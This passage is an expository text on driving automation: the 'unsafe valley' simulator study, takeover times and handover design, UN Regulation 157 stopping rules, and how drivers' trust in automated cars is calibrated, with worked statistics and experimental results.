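The experiment most closely tied to the valley is from 2008. Flemisch and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center in Braunschweig tested five men and five women aged 18 to 59 in a moving driving simulator. The road was a winding 3.5 km track with lanes in both directions and a 50 km/h speed limit. Drivers steered with a stick that could push back against the hand.

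Besides manual driving, there were three automated settings. The "assisted" setting nudged the driver towards the lane and the speed limit. The "highly automated" setting, also called "loose rein" after horse riding, used much stronger forces, so the driver only had to add a little force in curves and when accelerating. In the "fully automated" setting, the car did all the driving and the driver could let go of the stick. While the automation worked, drivers kept to their lane more precisely at higher levels of automation.

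At the end of each person's last run, the automation failed in a curve and a warning sounded. All five drivers in the fully automated setting left the road. The other five, who were in the highly automated setting, stayed on it, although some strayed briefly into the opposite lane. Higher speed probably doesn't explain the difference, because the fully automated car had a cautious controller and drove more slowly on average.

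The names of the settings can mislead a modern reader. In *Automation spectrum, inner / outer compatibility and other potentially useful human factors*, Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues (2008) used "highly automated" for vehicles that can do more than about half of the control while a human usually still takes an active part. The term covered some Japanese cars that combined adaptive cruise control with lane keeping assistance, which would be about Level 2 today. The drivers who stayed on the road were therefore in something like a Level 2 car that requires hands on the controls.

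The drivers who left the road were in a car closer to Level 3, since they had nothing to do until they were warned to take over. But a Level 3 car should normally keep driving for several seconds after it requests a takeover, whereas in the simulator the warning came after the failure. Someone who reads "highly automated" in its later German sense, roughly SAE Level 3, could conclude that Level 3 drivers recovered well, when the result suggests the opposite. A slide Flemisch later showed in a NATO lecture adds to the confusion because its text and figure label the conditions differently.

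Ten drivers are enough to show that the setting probably mattered. Flemisch and colleagues did not report a statistical test, but each driver met only one failure, so the two groups were separate and Fisher's exact test applies. Suppose the setting made no difference and five of the ten drivers would have left the road anyway. There are 252 ways to pick five people out of ten, and all five come from the same group in only two of them. The probability of such a split is therefore 2 in 252, or about 0.008. This assumes that the setting in which each driver met the failure was chosen at random, which the researchers do not state.

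The size of the effect is much less certain. If only 48% of all drivers would leave the road in the fully automated setting, five out of five would still do so in about 2.5% of such experiments (0.48⁵ ≈ 0.025). That makes 48% the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. By the same calculation, as many as 52% of all drivers might leave the road in the highly automated setting. The experiment shows that drivers probably left the road more often in the fully automated setting, but not that drivers always do so there or never do so in the highly automated setting.

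It is also unclear what helped the five who stayed on the road. They already had a hand on the stick and were adding force in the curve when the automation failed, while the others may have had to reach for the stick first. The highly automated setting also had a function that warned drivers leaving the lane and pushed the car back. Flemisch and colleagues do not say whether this function kept working after the failure. They call the data preliminary and advise caution.

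The researchers staged the failure in only two of the four settings, so even a much larger version of the experiment would not have revealed a valley. They found a drop between two neighbouring designs. To find the far side of a valley, they would also have needed a system so reliable that it hardly ever put a driver in this position.

### How a better machine can do more harm

A calculation shows how safety could fall and then rise even though the machine improves at every step. Suppose a manufacturer releases three versions of a car. Harm occurs when the car meets a situation it cannot handle and the driver fails to deal with it, so the harm per hour is the rate of those situations multiplied by the probability that the driver fails. The figures in the table are invented.

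| Version | Situations that need the driver | Chance that she fails | Harmful events per 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1 in 100 hours | 1% | 1 |
| Improved | 1 in 1,000 hours | 30% | 3 |
| Nearly driverless | 1 in 100,000 hours | 100% | 0.1 |

The improved car needs its driver a tenth as often as the basic one, but she is 30 times as likely to fail when it does, so the harm triples. The nearly driverless car needs her a hundredth as often as the improved car does. Her chance of failing rises only from 30% to 100%, so the harm falls to a thirtieth of the improved car's. Safety improves again beyond the valley because the driver's chance of failing cannot exceed 100%. Once she contributes nothing, any further improvement in the machine makes the car safer.

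The improved car would get out of the valley, matching the basic car's safety, if the driver failed 10% of the time instead of 30%, or if the car needed her once in 3,000 hours instead of once in 1,000. If the manufacturer assumed that she always failed, the car would have to go 10,000 hours between situations where it needed her to be as safe as the basic car.

Growing complacency is therefore not enough to create a valley. If the driver of the improved car failed 5% of the time, she would be five times as likely to fail as before, but the car would still do half as much harm as the basic one. In Arbital's example, the step from 99% to 99.99% reduces wrong decisions by a factor of 100, so the better car does more harm only if its driver becomes more than 100 times as likely to miss a wrong decision. She might, since she has to act on one day in a hundred instead of every day, but this would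 have to be measured.

The table also shows that a valley is compatible with the lumberjack meta-analysis, in which people tended to cope worse with failures when the machine did more. The driver's chance of failing rises with each level of automation, from 1% to 30% to 100%, so the most automated car is the worst one to be in when the automation fails. The valley appears only when we also count how often the automation fails. It could persist even if each failure did more damage at higher levels. If harmful events in the nearly driverless car were five times as severe as in the other two, they would count as 0.5 per 10,000 hours instead of 0.1, which is still half the harm of the basic car.

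### One axis, many designs

Flemisch and colleagues themselves described the line from manual to fully automated as a "strongly simplified" view. It leaves out much of what affects safety. Two Level 2 cars may do the same share of the driving while only one requires hands on the wheel. A driver-monitoring camera that recognises a phone could make a car safer without changing how much of the driving the car does. Such design choices add dimensions to the line, so there are several routes from manual to driverless, and one may cross an unsafe valley that another avoids.

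The single line also makes two views look more opposed than they are. Endsley and Kiris suggested that intermediate automation was the best compromise, whereas the idea of an unsafe valley implies that it is the worst. But a system can be intermediate because it leaves some of the decisions to a person or because it leaves them only the task of monitoring. Endsley and Kiris found that people who kept more control lost less awareness, which supports the first kind of system but not the second.

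Norman's 1990 article gives another reason not to blame the amount of automation alone. Its subtitle attributes the problem to "inappropriate feedback and interaction", not "over-automation". If he is right, keeping the operator informed could make the valley shallower, or remove it, without reducing the amount of automation.

The task matters too. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, debate whether driver and car should act on the controls together or take turns. The answer depends on how complex the environment is. In the 2008 experiment, drivers in the highly automated setting shared control, while those in the fully automated setting handed it over. A late response on a winding road causes problems within moments, so the difference between the two settings might be smaller on a straight, empty motorway.

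Aircraft show that a loss of attention does less harm when there is time to recover from it. Flemisch and colleagues counted airliners such as the Airbus A320 and the Boeing 777 as highly automated, and airlines have operated them for decades with a very good safety record. Their pilots still lose track of modes and miss things, as the crashes at Strasbourg and San Francisco suggest. But two trained pilots at cruising height usually have minutes to work out a fault, while one untrained driver in a curve may have a second or two.

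A car's SAE level is also not enough to show whether it is in the valley. Uber intended the prototype in the Tempe crash to drive itself eventually, but when it crashed it still depended on a test driver who had almost nothing to do.

No published study appears to have measured safety along the whole curve. The calculation above suggests this is hard because researchers would need to know how often each system meets a situation it can't handle and how often the driver then fails. Researchers can stage these situations in a simulator to estimate how often drivers fail, but this doesn't show how often the situations occur on the road. Simulator experiments also tend to test people who have used the system for about an hour rather than for months. Crash records reflect both rates, but they are hard to interpret when manufacturers do not report how many miles people drive with each system on.

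Harmful events are also rare. At the invented rates, 100,000 hours of driving in each version would produce about 10, 30 and 1 harmful events, respectively. Collecting those hours would take 274 drivers per version, each driving an hour a day for a year, all on comparable roads. Even then, one event would be too few to estimate the third version's rate with any precision.

Jessica Cicchino's comparison of Nissans and BMWs with and without Level 2 automation comes closest to giving two points on the real curve. She found no sign of a benefit, but this doesn't show that the automation made the cars less safe. Her method could miss a modest change in risk, but it would be less likely to miss a deep valley. If a tenth of all crashes normally happened on the miles where people used the feature, and the feature tripled the risk there, as in the invented example, total crashes would rise by 20%.

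Researchers can study control deficits without knowing the shape of the curve. They need to know how long a car can keep driving after a takeover request and how long its driver takes to get ready, and they can measure both in a simulator.

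## How control passes from machine to human

How long a driver takes to get ready depends on what she was doing when the car signalled her to take over. If she was reading, she first has to notice hazards, such as a lorry ahead, that she would already know about had she been watching the road. Lu and colleagues therefore describe driving at any moment by who is steering, who is controlling the speed and how closely the driver is monitoring.

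Driving can be divided into six states. State 1 is manual driving. In State 2.1 the car controls the speed and the driver steers, and in State 2.2 they swap these tasks. In the other three states the car does both, while the driver watches the road continuously (State 3), some of the time (State 4) or not at all (State 5). A driver who goes from State 3 to State 1 only has to take the controls. A driver who goes from State 5 to State 1 also has to work out what the surrounding traffic is doing.

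### Six ways for control to change hands

Lu and colleagues sort changes of control by whether the driver or the automation starts them, which of the two is in control afterwards, and whether the change is required. A change is required if whichever is driving can no longer do so safely, or if a rule mandates it.

| Who starts it | Who is in control afterwards | Required? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
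| Driver | Driver | No | She switches off adaptive cruise control on a clear road because she feels like driving |
| Driver | Driver | Yes | The car follows old lane markings into a work zone without warning, and she grabs the wheel |
| Driver | Car | No | She switches on a Level 2 feature on a quiet motorway |
| Driver | Car | Yes | She feels chest pain and lets the car drive |
| Car | Driver | Yes | The car reaches the end of its operational design domain and issues a takeover request |
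| Car | Car | Yes | She does not react to a stopped vehicle, and the car brakes by itself |

There are six types rather than eight because software has no preferences. It follows rules, so every change it starts counts as required.

Lu and colleagues see the most danger in changes where one party decides and the other gets control. When a car issues a takeover request, the driver may be reading. When a driver hands over because she feels ill, the car may be on a road it can't handle. A driver who chooses to take control is usually ready to drive. Optional changes tend to be safe because both parties can usually drive at the time, though switching on the automation in snow is an exception.

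Lu and colleagues describe some traffic jam assistants that switched off if the driver kept her hands off the wheel for 10 to 30 seconds. This rule discourages misuse, but it gives control to the driver just when there is evidence she isn't ready for it.

The classification understates the danger of failures that occur without a warning from the car. A driver who grabs the wheel in a work zone starts the transition herself, so she should be ready for it. But she has to notice the problem first, and Walter Huang apparently didn't when his Tesla steered towards the barrier. Lu and colleagues classify only completed transitions, so his crash fits none of their six types, and a count of transitions by type would leave out drivers who failed to act.

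### From the signal to a steady car

Suppose the commuter is reading on a tablet at 130 km/h with a Level 3 feature on, and the car detects that her lane is closed ahead. A chime sounds, the seat vibrates and a symbol lights up. She is more likely to notice one of several signals than a single one. She can feel a vibration while looking at a screen, but may not feel it through a thick coat or on a rough road.

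She then looks up, puts the tablet down, and moves her hands to the wheel and her feet to the pedals. She has to find out where the other vehicles are and how fast they are going before she can choose between braking and changing lanes. After she first moves the wheel or a pedal, she has to keep making corrections until the car is travelling steadily.

*Takeover times in highly automated driving (level3)*, a study by the German insurers' accident researchers (UDV), timed several of these steps with 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a driving simulator. After a very distracting drive, 90% of them had looked at the road within 3 to 4 seconds, had their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals within 6 to 7 seconds, and had switched off the automation within 7 to 8 seconds. But it took 12 to 15 seconds until 90% had looked at the mirror and the speedometer, which the researchers treated as signs that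 drivers understood the situation. Many drivers were therefore in control of the car for several seconds before they had checked what was behind them.

A driver can have her hands on the wheel before she understands the situation, because reaching for the wheel is the same practised movement whatever the hazard. To understand the traffic, she has to look in several directions, and she may have to look at a car twice to judge its speed. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) cites two studies in which the time people took to get physically ready hardly changed from one takeover situation to another. A sensor that detects hands on the wheel therefore can't show whether the driver knows what to do.

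Automation accounts for only part of the 12 to 15 seconds. People who were driving manually in the same situation also took time to check the mirror and speedometer, and drivers taking over from automation were at most 5 seconds slower. Some drivers crashed or nearly crashed after taking over, but UDV found that this happened about as often in manual driving. The researchers recommend leaving functions such as emergency braking on after the takeover.

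A car could hand over control in steps, by asking the driver to watch the road before it asks her to drive, or by returning the steering and the speed control one after the other. According to Lu and colleagues, the stepwise systems tested had not significantly improved driving or comfort. In a 1997 study of automated motorway lanes, drivers preferred to get everything back at once. This evidence is old and limited, but it gives some reason to doubt that passing through partial automation makes a takeover safer. Herzberger and colleagues' overlapping areas of ability would suggest that it does.

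### How long drivers take

Researchers use different endpoints when they measure takeover time. Liang and colleagues, who reviewed 100 articles, define it as the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, usually a turn of the wheel by more than 2 degrees or a press of the brake pedal by more than 10%. The driver has only begun to respond at that point, so the time budget also has to cover the manoeuvre itself.

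In the best-known experiment on time budgets, Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers either 5 or 7 seconds to take over at a simulated 120 km/h. As Liang and colleagues report, the mean takeover time was 2.10 seconds with the shorter budget and 2.89 seconds with the longer one. Drivers with 7 seconds therefore acted later but still had about 4.1 seconds left, compared with 2.9 seconds for the others. Across several such experiments, Lu and colleagues found that drivers with less time crashed more or braked and steered more harshly.

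Gold and colleagues concluded that drivers need at least 7 seconds to take over, and many later experiments used exactly 7. But Gold and colleagues also found that drivers' situation awareness was low even with that much time, so their figure is better read as a minimum than as a recommendation.

Drivers also tend to take over more slowly when they have more time to do so. In a study by Wu and colleagues (2024), the mean takeover time was 2.07 seconds when drivers had 3 seconds, 2.98 when they had 7 and 3.47 when they had 11, although it fell to 3.08 when they had 15. A short takeover time may therefore show only that the researchers gave drivers little time.

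Eriksson (2017), in *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, removed the pressure. He had found 25 papers on takeovers, in which the average warning time was 6.4 seconds and the average response time about 3 seconds. Most of them tested emergencies, whereas he expected most real takeovers to be routine, such as when a car leaves its operational design domain. ("Highly automated" here means SAE Level 3.)

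Twenty-six people drove at 70 mph (113 km/h) on a simulated motorway. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a voice and a symbol prompted them to take control from the car or hand it back. They had no deadline and were told to comply only when they felt safe. While the car drove itself, they had nothing else to do in one drive and read a magazine in another.

| | Median time to take over | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
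| Nothing else to do | 4.57 s | 1.98 s | 25.75 s |
| Reading a magazine | 6.06 s | 3.18 s | 20.99 s |

The slowest drivers may simply have waited for a quieter moment, so their times don't show that anyone needed 20 seconds or more. On the other hand, the participants expected another request within a minute. An owner who gets one after an hour of uneventful driving may be slower.

The largest collection of results is a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, which covered 520 cases from 129 studies. According to Liang and colleagues, mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. These figures are averages, so individual drivers' times must vary at least as widely.

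Drivers have taken over faster in real cars. Favarò and colleagues (2019) examined 1,143 takeovers during manufacturers' tests of automated cars in California and found that average takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds across manufacturers. This is weak evidence that owners would be as quick, because these were test drivers whose job was to supervise. Many of them were therefore probably in State 3 when they took over.

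### What slows a driver down

Gold (2016), in *Modeling of Take-Over Performance in Highly Automated Vehicle Guidance*, pooled 753 takeovers from six simulator experiments, again on SAE Level 3. He found that traffic density, the time budget, practice and age strongly affected how well people took over. The mental load of their previous task mattered less. Much of the remaining variation came from differences between drivers.

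Other studies also found slower takeovers in heavy traffic. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues (2016), younger drivers with no other task took an average of 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation in light traffic added only about 0.2 seconds. The evidence on age is less consistent. Körber and colleagues found no significant difference in takeover time between younger and older drivers, but among people who had been reading, Li and colleagues (2018) found averages of 3.61 seconds for younger drivers and 4.33 seconds for older ones.

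Gold's finding about other tasks seems to conflict with Eriksson's experiment, in which reading added 1.5 seconds. Part of the explanation may be that a magazine occupies the hands. Eriksson suggests that people needed time to put it down, and UDV found that drivers could have saved some time without having to put down a phone or tablet. A film on the car's built-in screen might therefore cause less delay than the same film on a tablet, even if it is just as absorbing.

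Practice makes these results harder to apply to owners. Drivers in Gold's experiments improved quickly over the first few takeovers and more slowly after that, so an experiment that averages several takeovers per person will tend to underestimate how long a new owner needs to take over the first time.

### Why the average is a poor target

Takeover times have a long tail, with most takeovers fairly quick and a few much slower. Suppose that 90 of 100 drivers need 4 seconds to respond and the other ten need 12. The average is 4.8 seconds. A manufacturer that allows 7 seconds allows nearly 50% more than the average, but all ten slow drivers will still respond too late. If a better warning signal halves the response time of the 90 quick drivers, the average drops to 3 seconds, but the ten slow drivers still need 12.

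Eriksson argues that designers should work from the range of takeover times rather than the mean or median. He notes that products fitted to the human body are commonly designed to accommodate 90% of people. For takeovers, even 95% is not enough. A driver who has to take over once a day and responds in time 95% of the time will be too late about 18 times a year. The car therefore also needs a safe way to handle late responses, however much time it gives the driver.

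### From seconds to metres

At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, a car travels about 253 metres during a time budget of 7 seconds.

| Speed | 5 s | 7 s | 10 s | 15 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 83 m | 117 m | 167 m | 250 m |
| 95 km/h | 132 m | 185 m | 264 m | 396 m |
| 130 km/h | 181 m | 253 m | 361 m | 542 m |

The driver cannot use all of that distance to get ready, because she needs some of it to brake. Suppose a broken-down car is 253 metres ahead when the request sounds, and the automation holds its speed until she acts. The braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. If she brakes hard, at 8 m/s², she needs about 82 metres and must start within 4.7 seconds of the request. At a gentler 4 m/s², she needs 163 metres and must start within 2.5 seconds. The average takeover time of 2.89 seconds in Gold and colleagues' 7-second condition would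 leave enough room for hard braking but not for gentle braking. A driver who took 6.06 seconds, the median for Eriksson's readers, could not stop in time even by braking hard. She might still be able to change lanes, but she may not have checked her mirror yet.

The car also has to detect the obstacle 253 metres away. The Ford in the Philadelphia crash detected the stationary Hyundai only 0.4 seconds before impact, too late for a takeover. Better sensors would help, but a vehicle can also pull out a few metres ahead, and the automation has to deal with such hazards itself.

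When a limit is predictable, the car can warn the driver much earlier. Eriksson criticises experiments that gave drivers between 0 and 12 seconds' warning of events such as roadworks and merging lanes, since maps and traffic services could often give the car this information in advance.

A driver who gets a very early request and sees nothing wrong may take it for a false alarm. The studies that Liang and colleagues list recommend time budgets ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. The recommendations vary partly because the studies tested different situations and partly because they judged success differently. One looked for the shortest safe budget, while others also considered comfort.

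*Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, 2026) examines how much time should remain after the driver responds. In a simulator, 57 people took over in three traffic densities and with three versions of a memory task, always with a 7-second takeover budget. Nobody crashed, but participants braked harder and felt more at risk in denser traffic. Results were best when 5 to 6 seconds remained after the driver's first deliberate input.

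That result does not show that giving people more time would have the same benefit. Because the time budget was always 7 seconds, the only people with 6 seconds left were those who had responded within about a second. They may have done better because they were more alert or had an easier situation, not because they had more time. Researchers would have to vary the time budget to separate these explanations.

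Liang also asked drivers how much time they would have liked, and most wanted more than 7 seconds. The thesis proposes predicting each driver's takeover time and adding 6.35 seconds if the prediction is 3 seconds or less, or 5.30 seconds if it is more. The average error against drivers' preferences was 13% smaller with this rule than with a fixed 7 seconds. But a longer fixed budget might have done as well, since 7 seconds was shorter than most drivers wanted. The rule also oddly gives some slower drivers less time. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds would get 9.35 seconds, while one at 3.1 seconds would get 8.40.

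### When nobody takes over

SAE International does not require a Level 3 system to be able to reach a safer state without human help, but UN Regulation 157 does. Many countries, including Japan and the members of the European Union, use this regulation to approve Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It originally covered speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment that took effect in 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h.

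Under the regulation, the car keeps driving after a takeover request and has to make the warning more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than 10 seconds after the request. The car may begin the manoeuvre at once if it or the automation has a severe fault. During the manoeuvre, the car switches on its hazard lights and slows down, normally at no more than 4 m/s². When a limit is known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the car has to make the request early enough to stop before reaching it.

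If a car travelling at 130 km/h held its speed for the full 10 seconds, it would cover 361 metres. Braking at 4 m/s² would then take another 9 seconds and 163 metres, so the car would stop about 524 metres from where it made the request. The car waits at least 10 seconds for a driver who does not respond, but a hazard may be less than 10 seconds away. If a collision is imminent, the car has to brake or swerve by itself.

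The UDV results suggest that most distracted drivers would switch the automation off within 10 seconds, but that some would do so before looking in the mirror. The car would then cancel a controlled stop even though the driver did not yet understand the situation.

### Leaving the stopped state

The least risky state a car can reach may still be dangerous, such as a standstill in a motorway lane with traffic approaching at 130 km/h. Kröger and Brettin (2026) argue in *Automated vehicles* that rules and research have concentrated on how a car stops and neglected what happens next.

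They consider privately owned cars that can drive themselves under certain conditions, with a remote operator to help after a stop. EU rules allow such a car to leave the stopped state only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. The rules contain little detail on how to move a car that is still faulty.

Sometimes both leaving a stopped car where it is and moving it carry an unacceptable risk. Suppose a car has stopped in a motorway lane because part of its power supply failed. The operator can leave it there or try to move it slowly to the hard shoulder. If she moves it, her connection to the car might drop halfway, or the fault might make the car swerve into the next lane. Other drivers who have started to steer around a stationary car may not expect it to move. On the hard shoulder she has more time, but the car would have to pull out into fast traffic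 to rejoin the motorway.

Like the plant operators Bainbridge described, the remote operator would suddenly have to deal with an unfamiliar fault, and much of her information would come from the car that has just failed.

Kröger and Brettin list almost 30 reasons a car might stop, from a software error to sudden fog. They worked through the possible decisions for five of these in brainstorming sessions with up to eight experts. Their work shows that the decisions are difficult, but not how often operators would face them or get them wrong. They suggest that a car perhaps should not drive itself at all on roads where it could not stop with acceptable risk. This would be safer than relying on an operator to intervene, though it could rule out many motorways without a hard shoulder.

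When a Level 3 car stops because its driver did not respond, she can normally still move it, unless she is ill or deeply asleep. In that case, emergency services or a remote operator would have to deal with a car that may be blocking a lane.

### Level 3 cars on the market

Few private buyers have been able to use Level 3. Mercedes-Benz introduced its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022 for motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h, and raised the limit to 95 km/h in 2025. BMW began offering a system for its 7 Series in Germany in 2024, for motorway use at up to 60 km/h. In early 2026, Mercedes launched a revised S-Class without Drive Pilot. It is unclear which Level 3 cars buyers can still order in late 2026.

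According to Liang, Mercedes gives the driver 10 seconds to take over, which matches the minimum wait in UN Regulation 157. Under the same assumptions as before, a car whose driver does not respond would stop about 200 metres after the request at 60 km/h and about 350 metres at 95 km/h, compared with 524 metres at 130 km/h. The low speed limits make Level 3 less useful on an open motorway, but they also greatly reduce the clear road a car needs if its driver does not respond.

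## Trust that matches what the system can do

A Level 3 car signals its driver to take over, but a Level 2 car might not, so its driver has to decide for herself when to watch closely and when to step in. Her decision depends partly on how much she trusts the car.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve her goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Reliance is what that person does, such as using the automation, checking it or overriding it. Trustworthiness is a property of the system and depends on how well it does the job in particular conditions.

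Whether a driver uses automation depends on more than trust. A tired commuter may switch on a feature she doesn't trust, while another may leave off a feature she trusts completely because her exit is a kilometre away. Lee and See explain such cases with a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Self-confidence also matters. In experiments by Lee and Neville Moray, operators tended to choose manual control when they trusted themselves more than the automation, and automatic control when their self-confidence was low.

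### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named the ways reliance on automation goes wrong. They defined "use" as choosing to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on automation when it can't do the job, as the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did in 1995. The ship's automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene, so it drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped, as some paper mill operators did when their employers installed automatic controllers. Parasuraman and Riley used "abuse" for cases where designers or managers automate a function without regard for the people who will have to work with it.

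Automation bias is a form of misuse. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes it as deferring to a system's output even when contradictory evidence is available. A driver may follow her navigation system past a "road closed" sign or, because no warning has sounded, fail to brake for a lorry she can see. In both cases she has the evidence in front of her and gives it too little weight, whereas a complacent driver hasn't looked for it.

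### What trust rests on

Lee and See sort the grounds for trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does and has done, process is how it works, and purpose is what its designers built it for. A driver whose car has slowed smoothly behind hundreds of lorries knows about its performance. If she has read that it ignores objects its sensors have never detected moving, she knows something about the process. If she knows that engineers designed the feature for use on motorways by an attentive driver, she understands its purpose.

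Trust can start from any of these grounds. In one experiment, operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose trusted it highly before they had used it much. Buyers who judge a system by its product name are in a similar position. Trust based on several grounds tends to be more stable than trust based on only one.

Good performance can also hide a gap in what someone knows about how a system works. The San Antonio driver had long experience with his Ford, but its manual left out an important limit on how it responded to stationary cars.

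### Trust against capability

Lee and See plot the automation's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical. Trust is "calibrated" on the diagonal, where it matches capability. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, which can lead to misuse, and points below it represent undertrust, which they call "distrust" and which can lead to disuse. Calibrated trust can become overtrust even if the driver's trust stays the same, because the car's capability can fall, as it does when she drives from a dry road into slush.

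Trust can also be wrong in every situation even when it is right on average. Suppose a car correctly handles 99% of hazards in dry weather and 81% in heavy rain, and meets equally many hazards in each. A driver who expects 90% in all weather is right about the average, but she overtrusts the car in the rain and undertrusts it in the dry. Lee and See would call this poor resolution, because a large change in the car's capability makes little difference to her trust.

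The specificity of trust is how closely it follows particular functions and moments. A driver with high functional specificity might trust the steering but not the braking. With high temporal specificity, her trust would drop as soon as slush covered the radar. People seem capable of at least functional specificity. In laboratory experiments, when one automatic controller developed a fault, operators lost trust in it but not in similar controllers that worked independently.

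The diagram is harder to use for measurement, because its axes have no common unit. Researchers often ask people to rate their trust from 1 to 7, whereas capability might be measured as a failure rate. If a driver gives a 5 to a car that fails once in 10,000 km, researchers cannot tell from the rating alone which side of the diagonal the driver is on. They can test whether ratings rise and fall with capability, or ask drivers to estimate the failure rate directly.

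### When to rely

Even a person whose trust is perfectly calibrated has to consider how bad a failure would be. A simple rule is to rely on a system without checking it when the expected loss from doing so is lower than from either checking it or doing the task oneself.

A route planner might choose a slow road on one trip in ten, adding 10 minutes to that trip. A driver who relies on it loses an average of one minute per trip. If checking the route takes three minutes, she is better off not checking.

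Now suppose, with invented figures, that a Level 2 feature meets a hazard it can't handle once in 100,000 km, or on one in 1,000 trips of 100 km. Each such hazard leads to a crash costing £1 million unless the driver steps in, and a watchful driver prevents 90% of these crashes. For each trip, she would pay £5 to avoid the tedium of watching the road throughout, or £8 to avoid the effort of driving manually. When she drives manually, she crashes on one trip in 100,000.

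| What she does | Effort | Expected cost of crashes | Total per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the feature without watching | £0 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| Uses the feature and watches | £5 | £100 | £105 |
| Drives manually | £8 | £10 | £18 |

The feature handles 99.9% of trips and the route planner only 90%, yet she should check the feature and not the route planner, even if she knows both failure rates exactly. Relying on the feature would be better than checking it only if it could go more than 18 million km between hazards it couldn't handle.

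On these figures, she would do even better to switch the feature off. Supervising it would be better than driving manually only if she prevented at least 98.7% of the crashes. So a Level 2 feature is worth using only if the driver supervises it very well or it rarely needs intervention.

The rule also affects how we should read experiments on complacency. Lee and See mention Moray's suggestion that people who miss some failures may be balancing the effort of monitoring against the chance of a failure. In a laboratory a missed malfunction harms nobody, so misses alone do not prove overtrust. But people who balanced the two sensibly would have checked a less reliable routine more, and the participants in Parasuraman's experiment apparently did not.

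Drivers respond to risk, at least roughly. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) had 40 people use a simulated Level 3 car in sunshine and then in heavy rain. In the rain, the car occasionally swerved a little towards the lane marking, and participants believed half their payment depended on how the drive went. They reported less trust, watched the road more and took over more often than in the sunshine. A real driver may still overlook harm to other people, such as those in the car she hits.

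### Why experience misleads

To apply the rule, a driver needs to know how often the system fails, and her own experience driving with it is a poor guide. Suppose it fails at random, on average once in 10,000 km. The chance of driving any one kilometre without a failure is 0.9999, so her chance of driving 5,000 km without one is 0.9999^5,000, or about 61%.

If a system fails on average once every 10,000 km, then out of 100 drivers who each cover 5,000 km, about 61 will see no failure, 30 will see one and nine will see more. No driver can see the true average of half a failure, so if they all judge by experience alone, about 61 will think the system perfect and the other 39 will think it fails at least twice as often as it does.

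A record without failures is weaker evidence of reliability than most people would expect. By a statistician's rule of thumb, a driver who has covered 5,000 km without a failure can be 95% confident only that the feature fails less than three times per 5,000 km on average, or about once in 1,700 km. To be equally confident that the feature in the table fails no more than once in 100,000 km, she would need to drive 300,000 km without a failure. At 15,000 km a year this would take 20 years, and the manufacturer would probably change the software many times in that period.

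Drivers who look away also miss some of the evidence of how well the system performs, which is one reason overtrust grows in Flemisch's "scissor". A driver who has switched the feature off in disgust doesn't find out whether it has improved. Lee and See suggest this is one reason trust did not fully recover in an experiment after the automation became more reliable. Small initial differences in trust can grow this way, as one driver tries a feature and comes to trust it while another never tries it.

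A manufacturer with a million cars on the road collects far more evidence in a day than an owner does in a lifetime. The obvious remedy for this gap is to tell drivers what the car cannot do.

### Eyes on the obstacle

One experiment suggests that telling drivers what the system can do is not enough. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested 106 Volvo employees whose jobs did not involve developing automated driving. Each spent half an hour on a test track in a car that steered itself and followed another car at up to 70 km/h. The car in front then swerved round an obstacle, either an inflatable dummy car or a full rubbish bag, about three seconds before the participant's car would reach it.

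In the first of three experiments, 30 people received brief instructions to supervise, and the car braked for the obstacle by itself. Eleven took their eyes off the road for more than eight seconds at some point, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Only one person steered before the car began to brake.

In the other two experiments, the car neither braked nor gave a warning. Sixteen people had read a two-page manual that stressed their responsibility to supervise. Another 60 had received half an hour of training, which explained that the car did not detect objects in the road and that they would have to brake or steer. All 76 got reminders if they looked away too much, and 30 of them also got reminders to hold the wheel.

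Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) re-examined the recordings and found that all but one driver had watched the road throughout the last two seconds, so inattention at the last moment does not explain the crashes. Having to hold the wheel made no clear difference. Among the 60 drivers with training, nine of the 30 who had to hold it crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who did not.

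Most of those who crashed had expected the car to deal with the obstacle, or realised too late that it wouldn't. One explained, "I thought that the car would brake or stop, thus I did not act."

Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who did not crash. Pipkorn and colleagues classed 46 drivers as having high trust and 26 as having low trust. All 21 drivers who crashed were in the high-trust group, but the other 25 in that group did not crash. Drivers gave these ratings after the event, so those who had just hit an obstacle may have reported high trust because it explained what they did. Pipkorn and colleagues treat the link as an association, not as proof that trust caused the crashes.

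The test track may also have made people more passive than they would be on a road. They worked for the company that made the car, researchers sat behind them, and they knew it was a test. Two of the five who crashed in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene.

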